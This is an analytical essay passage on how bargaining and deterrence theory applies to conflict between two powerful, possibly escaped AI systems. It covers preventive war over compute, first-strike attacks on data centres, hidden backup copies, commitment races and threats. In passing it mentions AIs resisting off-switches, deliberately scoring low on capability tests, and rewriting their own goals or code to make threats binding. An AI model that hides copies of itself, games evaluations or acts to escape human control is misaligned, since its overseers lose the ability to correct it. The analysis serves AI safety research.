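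Only part of this applies to two AIs. Humans improve slowly, so almost any growth in AI shifts power away from them. If A and B grow at the same rate, their chances of winning may not change at all. For a preventive war, one of them has to be about to pull ahead, which could happen in several ways:

- B might discover an algorithm that lets it do the same work with a tenth of the computing power. Its existing data centres could then do ten times as much, and A would see no new construction.
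- B might use that extra capacity to find further improvements, so that its lead compounds.
- B could fill new hardware with working copies of itself as soon as the machines were running, whereas a state needs years to raise and train soldiers.
- B might seize some of A's data centres. If each had 50 and B took 10, B would suddenly have one and a half times as many as A.

Machine learning produces some sudden gains. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions "grokking", in which a model's errors on unfamiliar examples fall rapidly long after its errors on training examples have levelled off. But this is only a gain on a particular task.

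Broader measures also show fast progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of tasks leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles about every four months. These figures measure the best models' capability at tasks, not military power or the gap between two rivals, but they suggest that short delays could matter. With a doubling time of four months, an AI eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

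A also has to see the shift coming. If B's discovery takes A by surprise, A has no chance to attack beforehand and gets a worse deal afterwards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states probably wouldn't start preventive wars over AI, partly because policymakers who have never faced such a threat are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It argues that a dangerous confrontation would be more likely if a rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid self-improvement.

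A is an AI itself, so it probably wouldn't dismiss the idea, but it might think a breakthrough unlikely. In the power-station example, A would keep the peace as long as it put the chance of its odds falling to 0.3 at about 15 per cent or less.

For preventive war to be worthwhile, victory also has to last. Suppose a defeated AI could rebuild from hidden copies and take everything back after three years. Winning would then be worth only 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648, or about 2.17. War now would be worth 1.52 to A and peace up to 1.59, so A would wait. Software is much easier to hide and restore than an army, which makes preventive war less attractive between AIs than between states. It would become attractive again if A could destroy every copy, or if B needed so much specialised hardware that there was nowhere to run its hidden copies.

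### Bargaining over computing hardware

In the case described so far, B's power grows regardless of what A agrees to. But if A and B are bargaining over computing hardware, any hardware A concedes can itself make B stronger. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia during the Munich Crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967, where the disputed territory was also a source of military power.

Powell describes Fearon's result that the two sides never fight if small concessions change the odds only slightly. The stronger side takes a little at a time, never enough at once to make the other prefer war. This is surprising because each concession strengthens B's next demand, so one might expect A to refuse them all.

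Suppose A has 60 data centres and B has 40, and together they produce one unit of output a year. B has a 55 per cent chance of winning a war that would again destroy 20 per cent of the output. War is worth 0.44 units a year to B, so it isn't satisfied with the 0.40 it gets from 40 data centres. If B demands two more and they raise its chance to 57 per cent, A gives them up, because conceding is worth at least 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.43 × 8 = 3.68 to A, while fighting is worth 0.45 × 8 = 3.6. Over many years, A might lose most of its data centres this way without a war.

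Now suppose a forty-first data centre would let B train a much stronger successor, raising B's chance of winning a war to 90 per cent. Giving up that data centre would leave A with 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 = 1.31, so A refuses. B then attacks because war is worth more to it than the 40 data centres it has.

How big a jump in power must be to lead to war depends on who makes the offers. Powell finds that if the side demanding more makes them, a jump of any size can lead to war between sufficiently patient agents. If the side giving ground makes them, the jump has to be about 25 percentage points when war destroys 20 per cent of the output.

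Goldstein applies the idea to two possible disputes between humans and AIs, over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep a switch that turns it off. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because allowing limited improvement still allows a limited shift in power. Fearon's result suggests that this is too pessimistic, since the two sides can bargain over small shifts. A compromise over the off-switch looks harder, because there is little middle ground between an AI that people can turn off and one that they can't.

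A and B might avoid the problem by trading the benefits of hardware instead of the hardware itself. A could keep its 60 data centres and use some of them to store B's archives. Storage worth slightly more than four data centres would make B prefer peace to war, without bringing B closer to its new successor. If A stopped providing the storage, B would still have its 55 per cent chance of winning, so A would have a reason to continue.

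### What it would take to make peace credible

Clifton writes that B could prevent this kind of attack by committing either not to become significantly more powerful or to compensate A for its weaker bargaining position.

Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about humans and AI. In his two-period model, humans can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI after the first period. They will halt it if they expect the later deal to leave them worse off, even when some later division would have been better for both sides. This waste disappears if the AI can commit in advance to a later division. Mohseni adds that such a commitment is most likely to work if the two sides arrange it while humans still have leverage, because the AI will have more power over the terms later. A and B would likewise have to make B's promise binding before B pulled ahead. But if they failed, A might have no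 peaceful way to halt B's growth, since A doesn't build or run B.

B could try to compensate A in advance. In the power-station example, B can credibly offer 3.16 but A wants 5.6, so B would have to give A another 2.44 units, or almost two and a half years of the station's output. B would already have to own that much and transfer it in a form that it couldn't take back once it was stronger. Extra data centres would be a poor choice unless A could defend them. Theorems would be better, because B can't undo a proof that A already has.

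B could also guarantee payment by putting assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider this as a way for the United States to reassure rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If B promises A 56 per cent of the electricity every year, B could gain 3.2 units by breaking its promise next year and cutting A's share to 24 per cent. The deposit would have to be worth more than that to B, and its holder would have to keep it safe from B even when B was at its strongest. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that looks enormous today could seem trivial after AI has transformed the economy.

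B can't solve the problem by destroying some of its own resources to prove its good intentions. Patell and Guest explain that an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it grows, so it would make the same sacrifice and break its word later.

An agreed limit on growth might require less of B. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out AI systems that improve AI systems. But to keep the peace between A and B, the limit wouldn't have to stop growth. In the power-station example, B could safely gain 5 percentage points a year. The two could also grow as fast as they liked if they stayed level with each other.

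But each side has to check that the other is obeying the limit. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to be confident that the AI systems it knows about lack dangerous abilities and that no others exist. This could mean tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres. Restrictions built into chips might help but could take several years to develop. An AI that obeyed every limit might still do research that led to new weapons, or help to build a successor without the limits. Counting chips also wouldn't reveal that B had discovered a better algorithm.

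Test scores wouldn't solve the problem either, because a limit based on them would give B a reason to deliberately score low. Mohseni shows that AIs can have this incentive whatever their goals when humans impose a similar limit on them.

A and B could instead put new hardware under joint control. New data centres would run only if both approved, and each side would get an agreed share of the work. Output could then grow without giving either side more computing power to use against the other. This would address the danger from copying onto new machines, but it wouldn't cover new algorithms that B could run on its old ones.

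For this to work, A would need a veto that B couldn't get around by buying chips from another manufacturer or building its own factory. Similarly, Mohseni finds that when an AI can buy an input from several identical suppliers, none of them gains any leverage from providing it. Joint control would therefore have to cover every major source of chips. The locks would also have to withstand B's future abilities, and the sites would have to be hard to capture. If either side could seize a shared data centre and break its locks, the agreement would give both sides a new reason to attack first.

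## First-strike advantages and offence dominance

Two AI systems can have a reason to attack each other even if their relative strength isn't going to change. Whether they do depends partly on offence dominance, which means that attacking takes fewer resources than defending against the attack, and partly on first-strike advantage, which is how much a system improves its chance of winning by attacking first instead of being attacked first. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes the effects of each side's investment from the effects of moving first.

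Suppose A and B each own drones that can wreck a power station. A drone costs $1,000 and shooting one down costs $10,000, so offence is dominant. But both sides keep their drones in hidden bunkers that no attack can reach. Each side can do as much damage by striking second as by striking first, so neither gains by hurrying, even though offence is dominant. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, makes this point about submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which can still retaliate after a first strike if the enemy can't find them.

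A first-strike advantage can also exist when defence is dominant. Raising a drawbridge takes little effort and makes a castle very hard to storm, but a neighbour who attacks while the drawbridge is down can win easily. Similarly, a data centre might be able to block any online attack by disconnecting from the internet, but still be vulnerable to an attack that arrives before it disconnects.

### When no division is stable

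In the basic bargaining model, A's chance of winning was the same whoever started the war. Fearon drops this assumption. Let f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and let g be A's chance of winning if B strikes first. War still reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b.

If A attacks, it expects f − a, so it keeps the peace only if its share x is at least that large. If B attacks, it wins with probability 1 − g and expects 1 − g − b. B therefore keeps the peace only if A's share is no more than g + b. A stable division must satisfy both conditions:

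f − a ≤ x ≤ g + b

Such a division exists only if f − g ≤ a + b, meaning the first-strike advantage is no larger than the two sides' combined costs. In the table below, each side's cost is 0.1.

| f | g | First-strike advantage | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Stable division? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.575 | Yes |

Even in the first case, some deals are better for both sides than war. If they attacked at the same moment and A had a 55 per cent chance of winning, A would expect 0.45 and B would expect 0.35, so both would prefer to split the prize 55 to 45. But after agreeing to that split, either side could gain 0.05 by launching a surprise attack. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated encounters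 don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the attacker.

The less damage a war would do to each side, the smaller the first-strike advantage needed to make peace unstable. If the damage to each side would equal only 1% of the prize's value, an advantage of just over 2 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough.

"Offensive advantage" can also mean that the attacker loses less than the defender. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning no matter who attacks, and the attacker loses 0.05 from the fighting while the defender loses 0.15. A then accepts any deal that gives it at least 0.55, and B accepts any deal that gives A at most 0.65. The range of deals both accept is half as wide as it would be if each side lost 0.1, but some deals remain as long as the attacker loses something from the fighting. A third meaning is that wars end more often in total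 victory or total defeat. Fearon points out that this can make war less attractive to a side that cares most about survival.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every stable division. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed that striking first would help them enormously, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages are more likely to narrow the range of stable divisions and make other problems worse. In the second row of the table, for example, A and B would fail to agree if A rated its own chances more than 5 percentage points higher than B rated them, compared with 20 points without a first-strike advantage.

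Two AI systems that had only just escaped would be less reassured by years of peace, since neither would have lived with the other's weapons for long. They might also misjudge who would benefit from attacking. The political scientist Van Evera argues that beliefs about the balance between offence and defence affect the risk of war even more than the actual balance does. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance heavily towards defence before the First World War, and many historians think the European powers failed to notice.

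### The fear of surprise attack

A might also attack because it suspects that B is about to attack. Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects this. Each side's small suspicion gives the other a reason to strike.

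In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of the book, Schelling asked whether small suspicions could build up like this between rational players. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness when it should wait, and both know this.

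If both choose to wait, there is a 64 per cent chance that neither attacks. Each side is as likely to surprise the other as to be surprised, and these outcomes cancel out, so waiting is worth 0.64. Attacking a rival that has chosen to wait is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both therefore wait, and since each can work out that the other will, neither has any further reason to fear an attack.

If the risk of a mistaken attack is 80 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point in this example is 50 per cent, below which neither side's suspicion increases the other's.

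But one unreliable side is enough to start a war. If B's risk of a mistaken attack is 60 per cent and A's is 20 per cent, A gets 0.12 by waiting and 0.2 by attacking. B would prefer to wait, but knows that A will attack, so it attacks too. A would be better off if it couldn't surprise B, because it would then have no reason to attack and B would have no reason to fear it. Schelling compares A and B to two wary business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

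Schelling did find ways in which fear could grow gradually. If the householder and the burglar shoot from nervousness, each can make the other more nervous and so more likely to shoot. Calm players can have the same problem if they rely on imperfect alarms, because making an alarm less likely to miss an attacking plane usually makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for one.

Suppose A's alarm misses 10 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a false alarm that makes A attack. A could make it more sensitive, so that it misses 2 per cent of attacks but has a 5 per cent chance each year of such a false alarm. B would then be in more danger from A's mistakes, which would give B a reason to make its own alarm more sensitive. Both might be safer if they made their alarms less sensitive, but Schelling notes that an agreement to do this is hard to enforce, because the settings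 depend partly on how each side will judge evidence in a future crisis.

Inspecting each other's alarm code might help, but A would be reluctant to show B its code if doing so also revealed how to attack without setting off the alarm.

### What could make AI systems strike first

Nobody has measured f and g for two rival AI systems, so it's only possible to say what would push them apart or together.

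A first strike is more tempting when the target is concentrated. If B runs in ten large data centres, A might be able to disable all of them in one night. Finding and disabling 10,000 small sites at the same time would be much harder.

Shared software can undo the benefit of spreading out. If all 10,000 sites run the same operating system, a single flaw might let A into every one of them. A may run that system too. Repairing its own machines might then alert B to the flaw, but leaving them unrepaired would expose A to attack if B found the flaw independently. The flaw could also stop working whenever B updated its software, so A has a reason to use it soon.

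A fast attack also leaves its target almost no time to work out whether an alarm is real. If A can shut B down in two seconds, B could respond just as quickly, but it would have less time to catch a mistake.

### Backups and second strikes

Schelling argues that a balance of terror is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, which nuclear strategists call a secure second strike. He calculates how hard it would be to destroy that ability. In his example, B needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each of A's missiles has an even chance of destroying one of B's. A must fire all its missiles at once, without seeing which ones hit.

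| Missiles B has | Missiles A must fire to leave B with 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 2,400 |

An attacker therefore has to increase its missiles by a larger proportion than the defender to keep up, so the balance can be more stable when both sides have more missiles. The same calculation would apply to B's computing sites if each attack succeeded or failed independently. But if one software flaw could disable all 800 sites, they would offer little more protection than a single site. For AI systems, having different hardware and software at each site could matter as much as the number of sites.

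A hidden backup isn't enough for a second strike. Suppose B stores a complete copy of itself on a disk in a mine. The copy could survive A's attack, but it couldn't do anything until someone connected the disk to a large computer. The disk may be enough if B only wants to outlive the war, but to deter A, B also needs machines that A can't reach and a way of using them to hurt A.

A secure second strike can restore peace in the example where f is 0.7 and g is 0.4. Suppose B's hidden machines would do A extra damage worth 0.15 of the prize if A struck first. A's cost of attacking rises from 0.1 to 0.25, so A accepts any share above 0.45. B still accepts any division that gives A up to 0.5. Divisions that give A between 0.45 and 0.5 are therefore stable, although the first-strike advantage is unchanged.

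These hidden machines deter A only if A believes they exist, but showing A where they are would let A destroy them. B might reveal one site in ten, chosen at random, and move the equipment afterwards. That works only if A can't use the inspection to find the other nine.

B may also have no reason to retaliate once it has lost, which makes its threat less convincing. Automatic retaliation would solve that problem. *Colder Wars*, an essay about war between stars, describes a fleet that waits in deep space for a regular signal from home and attacks if the signal stops. B could give the same instruction to programs hidden on distant computers, but an ordinary network failure could then start a war. If A and B each had a system with a 1 in 200 chance of misfiring every year, the chance of at least one misfire in 50 years would be about 39 per cent.

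Defensive technology can also be very destabilising, and *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives missile defence as an example. Suppose B has 100 attack drones and A can shoot down only ten. If B attacks first, 90 get through. If A first destroys 90 of them on the ground, it can shoot down the remaining ten. Even this weak defence, combined with a surprise attack, removes B's ability to retaliate.

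### Knowing whom to blame

Deterrence also depends on the victim finding out who attacked it. *Colder Wars* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because the fallout from a bomb reveals which country made the material. A cyberattack needn't leave a physical trace like this, and A could launch one from machines it had stolen.

If A and B are the only powerful AI systems and B is harmed, B has an obvious suspect, but it still has to rule out an accident or an attack by humans. A third system, C, makes the attacker harder to identify, since A could attack B from C's computers and leave B to retaliate against C. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a third party could deliberately provoke a war in this way.

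But deterrence doesn't require perfect attribution. Suppose A would gain 0.1 of the prize by secretly attacking B, and would lose 0.3 if B retaliated. If B has a 40 per cent chance of identifying A and retaliating, A's expected loss from retaliation is 0.12, which is more than it would gain from the attack.

The greater danger is that B blames the wrong system. If C expects B to blame it for attacks it didn't make, C has a reason to strike B first. If B waits for better evidence, C is safer, but A has time to finish destroying B's weapons. B can safely wait only if enough of its weapons would survive, so a secure second-strike capability also makes it easier for B to identify the attacker.

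### How investment changes the balance

The balance between offence and defence can change even if the technology stays the same and both sides increase their spending equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't.

Suppose B's software has N flaws. The attacker finds e of them and the defender finds and repairs d of them, each searching at random. On average, the number the attacker can still use is:

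e × (N − d)/N

If there are ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find two at random, the defender will on average fix a fifth of the flaws the attacker finds, leaving the attacker 1.6 usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

More searching for flaws helps the attacker at first, because the two sides usually find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its defences and a large one can cover the whole front.

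The calculation assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that each side finds flaws independently of the other. A and B would probably keep writing new software, and the defender wins in the long run only if it can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. But automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation unclear.

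Physical attacks may not follow the same pattern. Suppose each defensive missile has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the missile it targets. On average, two attacking missiles get through when each side fires ten, and 200 get through when each side fires 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might eventually favour the defender, since drones can hover around a target and stop several attackers in turn, but they call this far from certain. So an AI could become very hard to hack while its power supply became easier to bomb.

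If offence starts with a very strong advantage, a gradual shift towards defence might make A and B worse off before it makes them better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one. A moderate offensive advantage forces them to spend heavily on arms to deter attacks, and any wars are large. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less destructive.

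### What cyber tests can show

Official evaluations of AI cyber capabilities are better evidence of how well an AI can attack than of how it would fare in a war with another AI. Evaluators can measure how far a model gets into a simulated company network, but no rival AI defends that network. An AI's score could double without improving its chance of beating a rival if the rival's defences had improved just as quickly.

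The UK AI Security Institute's four-month doubling time for task length also doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Anthropic's feuding agents attacked one another, but the experiment didn't compare the results of striking first and second.

A more useful test would give two AI systems similar networks to run and let them attack each other. The evaluators would vary which side moved first and how much warning the other received. They could estimate f and g by counting how often each side won. Repeating the test with hidden backups would show whether the loser could recover and retaliate. However, a test on an isolated network couldn't show how easily a real AI could hide machines around the world.

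## Races to commit and incompatible demands

An AI system can also gain by moving first without attacking. If it commits to a demand it can't withdraw, its rival has to choose between giving way and fighting. But if both systems commit to incompatible demands before either learns of the other's, neither can give way.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver is now the only one who can prevent the crash.

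Suppose A and B are in a similar position over 100 data centres. Each cell shows how many data centres A gets, then how many B gets.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A stands firm** | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

If B yields, A gets more by standing firm (70 instead of 50), but if B stands firm, A gets more by yielding (30 instead of 10). So if A binds itself to stand firm and B learns of this in time, B yields and A gets 70.

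Now suppose each side has to decide whether to bind itself before it knows whether the other has done so. Each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is already bound. If neither binds itself, they split the data centres evenly. Binding itself is worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52 to each side, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44, so both bind themselves and each gets 10. Each would have waited only if it had thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to be bound.

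This is a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself to a demand first, so that the other must give way. It ended in incompatible commitments. Each side bound itself without knowing of the other's commitment, and their demands could not all be met. The war was a case of miscoordination, because each side guessed wrong about the other.

### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo argues that such races could trap advanced AI systems. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, and calls them both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They will also give in to a credible threat if resisting would leave them worse off, even if the other side made the threat purely to exploit them. Each therefore wants to commit before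 the others do.

Concern for reputation usually limits races to commit. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money because paying once would invite more bullying. But A and B might be fighting over more than either could win back later, perhaps with nobody else watching. Kokotajlo adds that early commitments can be advantageous even in repeated games where reputation matters a lot.

The agents would all benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing to anything. But each gains by committing while the others are still learning, so an AI might bind itself while it understands very little and remain stuck with the result after becoming much wiser. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but had no way to make herself carry out the threat.

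Kokotajlo expects AI systems to have more trouble with threats than people do, partly because an AI could rewrite its own code to make a threat binding. He also suspects that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and that some might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

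### What it means to commit first

The agent that commits first doesn't necessarily win a commitment race. Suppose A binds itself on Monday to demand 70 data centres and sends B a letter saying so. If B reads the letter before binding itself, it yields. But if B leaves the letter sealed until it has bound itself on Friday, A gains nothing from committing four days earlier.

A can also win before it has done anything, because B may yield on Sunday if it predicts that A will bind itself on Monday. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and yields at any moment to the commitments it has learned about.

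Races to commit give agents a reason to avoid thinking about each other. Learning more about agent A might help agent B find a good deal, but if B learns that A will stand firm, B has to yield. So B may prefer to decide in ignorance, when it is most likely to make a demand that A can't accept.

### Two fair rules that clash

Demands can clash even if neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. When they meet many years later, they discover that they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

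Economists use both solutions as standards for a reasonable deal. We can compare them by setting each side's utility at 0 for war and 1 for getting everything.

- The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' utilities. An argument in its favour is that removing deals nobody would have picked never changes the answer.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. An argument in its favour is that if new possibilities let one side get more at every level of the other's utility, that side never ends up with less.

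Suppose A's utility is simply its share of the data centres, while B gets more utility from its first data centres than from its last. Specifically, let the best available deals satisfy:

u_B = 1 − u_A²

An even split would then give A a utility of 0.5 and B a utility of 0.75.

The Nash solution maximises u_A × (1 − u_A²). This is greatest when 1 − 3u_A² = 0, so u_A is 1/√3, or about 0.577, and u_B is about 0.667. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the two utilities are equal because each side could get at most 1. Solving u = 1 − u² gives about 0.618 for both.

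| Rule | Utilities (A, B) | Data centres out of 100 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577, 0.667 | 57.7, 42.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618, 0.618 | 61.8, 38.2 |

A does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B does better under the Nash rule. If each commits to the rule that favours it, A demands 61.8 data centres and B demands 42.3, for a total of 104.1. If both must also fight anyone who asks for more than a fair share, they lose everything in a dispute over four data centres. They then behave like the unforgiving agents described earlier, although neither intended to.

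If each had adopted the rule that favours the other, the demands would have added up to only 95.9. But there are respectable arguments for both rules, so an agent can easily convince itself that the rule that gives it more is right.

### Why stronger promises don't help

Preventive wars happen because promises are not binding enough. The power to bind itself would let B reassure a rival, but it could also lock B into a demand that the rival will never meet, which is how a commitment race goes wrong.

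DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), which sets out research plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs. Two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60 per cent of the same resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has built, so both may finish before either discovers that the demands are incompatible. The theorem on conditional commitments avoids this problem by assuming that each side's commitment can respond to the other's actual commitment.

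A could make its demand conditional, asking for 60 per cent unless it finds that B has already made an incompatible commitment. But B would then have a reason to demand 70 per cent, knowing that A will back down. DiGiovanni points out that an AI which foresees this may stick with an unconditional demand.

Stronger promises can also make threats more common. Suppose A could wreck 30 of B's data centres but would lose 5 of its own in the attack, and it demands 10 data centres for leaving B alone. If A can't bind itself to attack when B refuses, the threat is not credible, because after a refusal A would lose 5 data centres by attacking and gain nothing. A therefore has no reason to make the threat.

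If A can bind itself, most rivals will pay, but some may have bound themselves never to do so. If A thinks 30 per cent of rivals have done this, the threat is worth an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 to A, so it makes the threat. A has to attack when a rival refuses, which happens three times in ten, and 35 data centres are lost. More credible commitments could therefore lead to the greater losses that Clifton warned about. A would stop making such threats only if it thought more than two thirds of its rivals would refuse.

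### Refusing to reward bullies

Yudkowsky objects that rational agents wouldn't reward a rival for binding itself first. If A is stubborn only because it expects B to yield, B can take away A's reason for being stubborn by not yielding.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* explains a rule for how often to refuse an unfair offer. It uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose an even split is fair, but the proposer demands $6. The responder should accept with a probability slightly less than 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better by being fair. The responder doesn't refuse every time, because the proposer may have made an honest mistake.

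| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% of the time | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% of the time | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% of the time | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

Under the rule, the two fairness standards would lead to about a 7 per cent chance of war instead of certain war. If A demands 61.8 data centres and B thinks 57.7 would be fair, B accepts with a probability just under 57.7/61.8, or about 93 per cent.

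But the rule deters A only if A expects its rivals to follow it. Suppose 10 per cent of them will accept anything, and A can't tell which ones. Demanding $9 gets A about $5.40 on average (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5), more than the $5 it would get from a fair split. To deter A, the other rivals would have to accept the $9 demand less than 51 per cent of the time, rather than less than 56 per cent. If 60 per cent will accept anything, A expects $5.40 from them alone, so the rest couldn't deter it even by refusing every time.

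The rule also can't undo a demand that A has already bound itself to. B loses money by refusing, and the refusal is useful only if it is part of a policy that other agents take into account. A might also have a policy, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own. Each side would then be refusing in order to change the other's behaviour, and neither could change.

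Kokotajlo agrees that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well, but he is less sure about the AIs people will actually build. Developers might design an AI to follow standard theories of rational choice, under which an agent makes the best reply to whatever others do. An AI might also pick up this habit early and be caught in a race before it learns better. But he expects many AIs to have learned some defences against exploitation, which would make bullying less attractive. The calculation above suggests that the appeal of bullying depends on how many easy victims a bully expects to find.

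### Deciding before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) does not need to rush to commit. It comes under pressure to yield only when it learns what the other side has committed to, so it can put off finding out, think for as long as it likes, and then commit to a moderate demand. If both sides do this, their demands should roughly match.

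The post adds a graded punishment in case they don't. Suppose both sides demand 51 points of a 100-point pie. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49 points, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. They start with 50 points each and cut each other down to 49. Both are now 2 points short, so each destroys 1 more point, which increases the shortfall and leads to further cuts. The process settles at 47 points each, so the clash destroys 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.

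Without the extra half-points, each side would only cut the other back to 49, and one of them could safely demand 70. It would get 70 against a rival that asked for only 30, and 49 against any other.

This rule destroys three times the amount by which the two demands exceed the pie. In the dispute between the two fairness standards, it would destroy about 12 of the 100 data centres. But two demands of 60 per cent, as in DiGiovanni's example, would leave each side with only 20 per cent, and two demands of two thirds would destroy everything. The rule is therefore much more useful for agents that have thought carefully and disagree slightly than for agents that have committed in haste.

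The post's author soon had doubts, partly because A might be unable to think about what to demand without accidentally imagining B well enough to learn B's commitment. A few days later, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. B could add an exception to its own commitment and yield to any rival that bound itself to an extreme demand before knowing that B would make this exception.

The exception seems to have no downside for B. It avoids war with these rivals and doesn't encourage anyone to become one, since it excludes everybody who knew about it. But if agents generally reason this way, those that commit blindly to extreme demands will win, and the race will start again. The author still thinks the graded punishment might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

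### Reconsidering an early commitment

AIs that commit early might still leave themselves room to reconsider. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, considers agents that are updateless, which means they follow the policy that looked best from their starting point, whatever they learn later. Rivals have little to gain by threatening an agent they know is updateless. But the agent's original policy may not account for a possibility it hadn't thought of.

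In one version of Chicken, B can perfectly predict what A will do. A gets 0 if B swerves and A drives straight, −1 if A swerves to avoid B, and −10 if they crash. A normal B drives straight only if it predicts that A will swerve, so A does best against it by never swerving. But suppose there is a probability p that B is crazy and will drive straight whatever A does. A's expected payoff is then −10p if it never swerves, and −1 if it swerves whenever B drives straight, since even a normal B will then drive straight. A should therefore be willing to swerve if p is more than 10 per cent.

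Now suppose A hadn't thought of crazy drivers when it decided never to swerve, and first considers the possibility when it sees B driving straight at it. A closed-minded agent sticks to its policy, and if B is crazy, they crash. An open-minded agent asks what it should have decided at the start if it had known that crazy drivers existed. It swerves if it should have put the chance of a crazy driver at 50 per cent, but drives on if it should have put it at 5 per cent.

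This kind of open-mindedness would prevent some disasters, but a normal B can exploit it by driving straight to make A think of crazy drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that in some cases an agent can't both follow the policy it now considers best and be safe from this trick. They think following that policy is more important. An open-minded AI might still decide to become closed-minded, for example because rivals would find a fixed policy easier to predict and so more convincing.

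### Changing goals to bargain better

An AI could also bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might alter its own goals to get better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail.

In the data-centre version of Chicken, A could make itself dislike yielding as much as it dislikes losing 25 data centres. Yielding when B stands firm would then be worth 30 − 25 = 5 to A, less than the 10 it gets from war. A will now stand firm whatever B does, and if B can see this, B yields. A ends up with 70 data centres, so the change serves its original goal very well.

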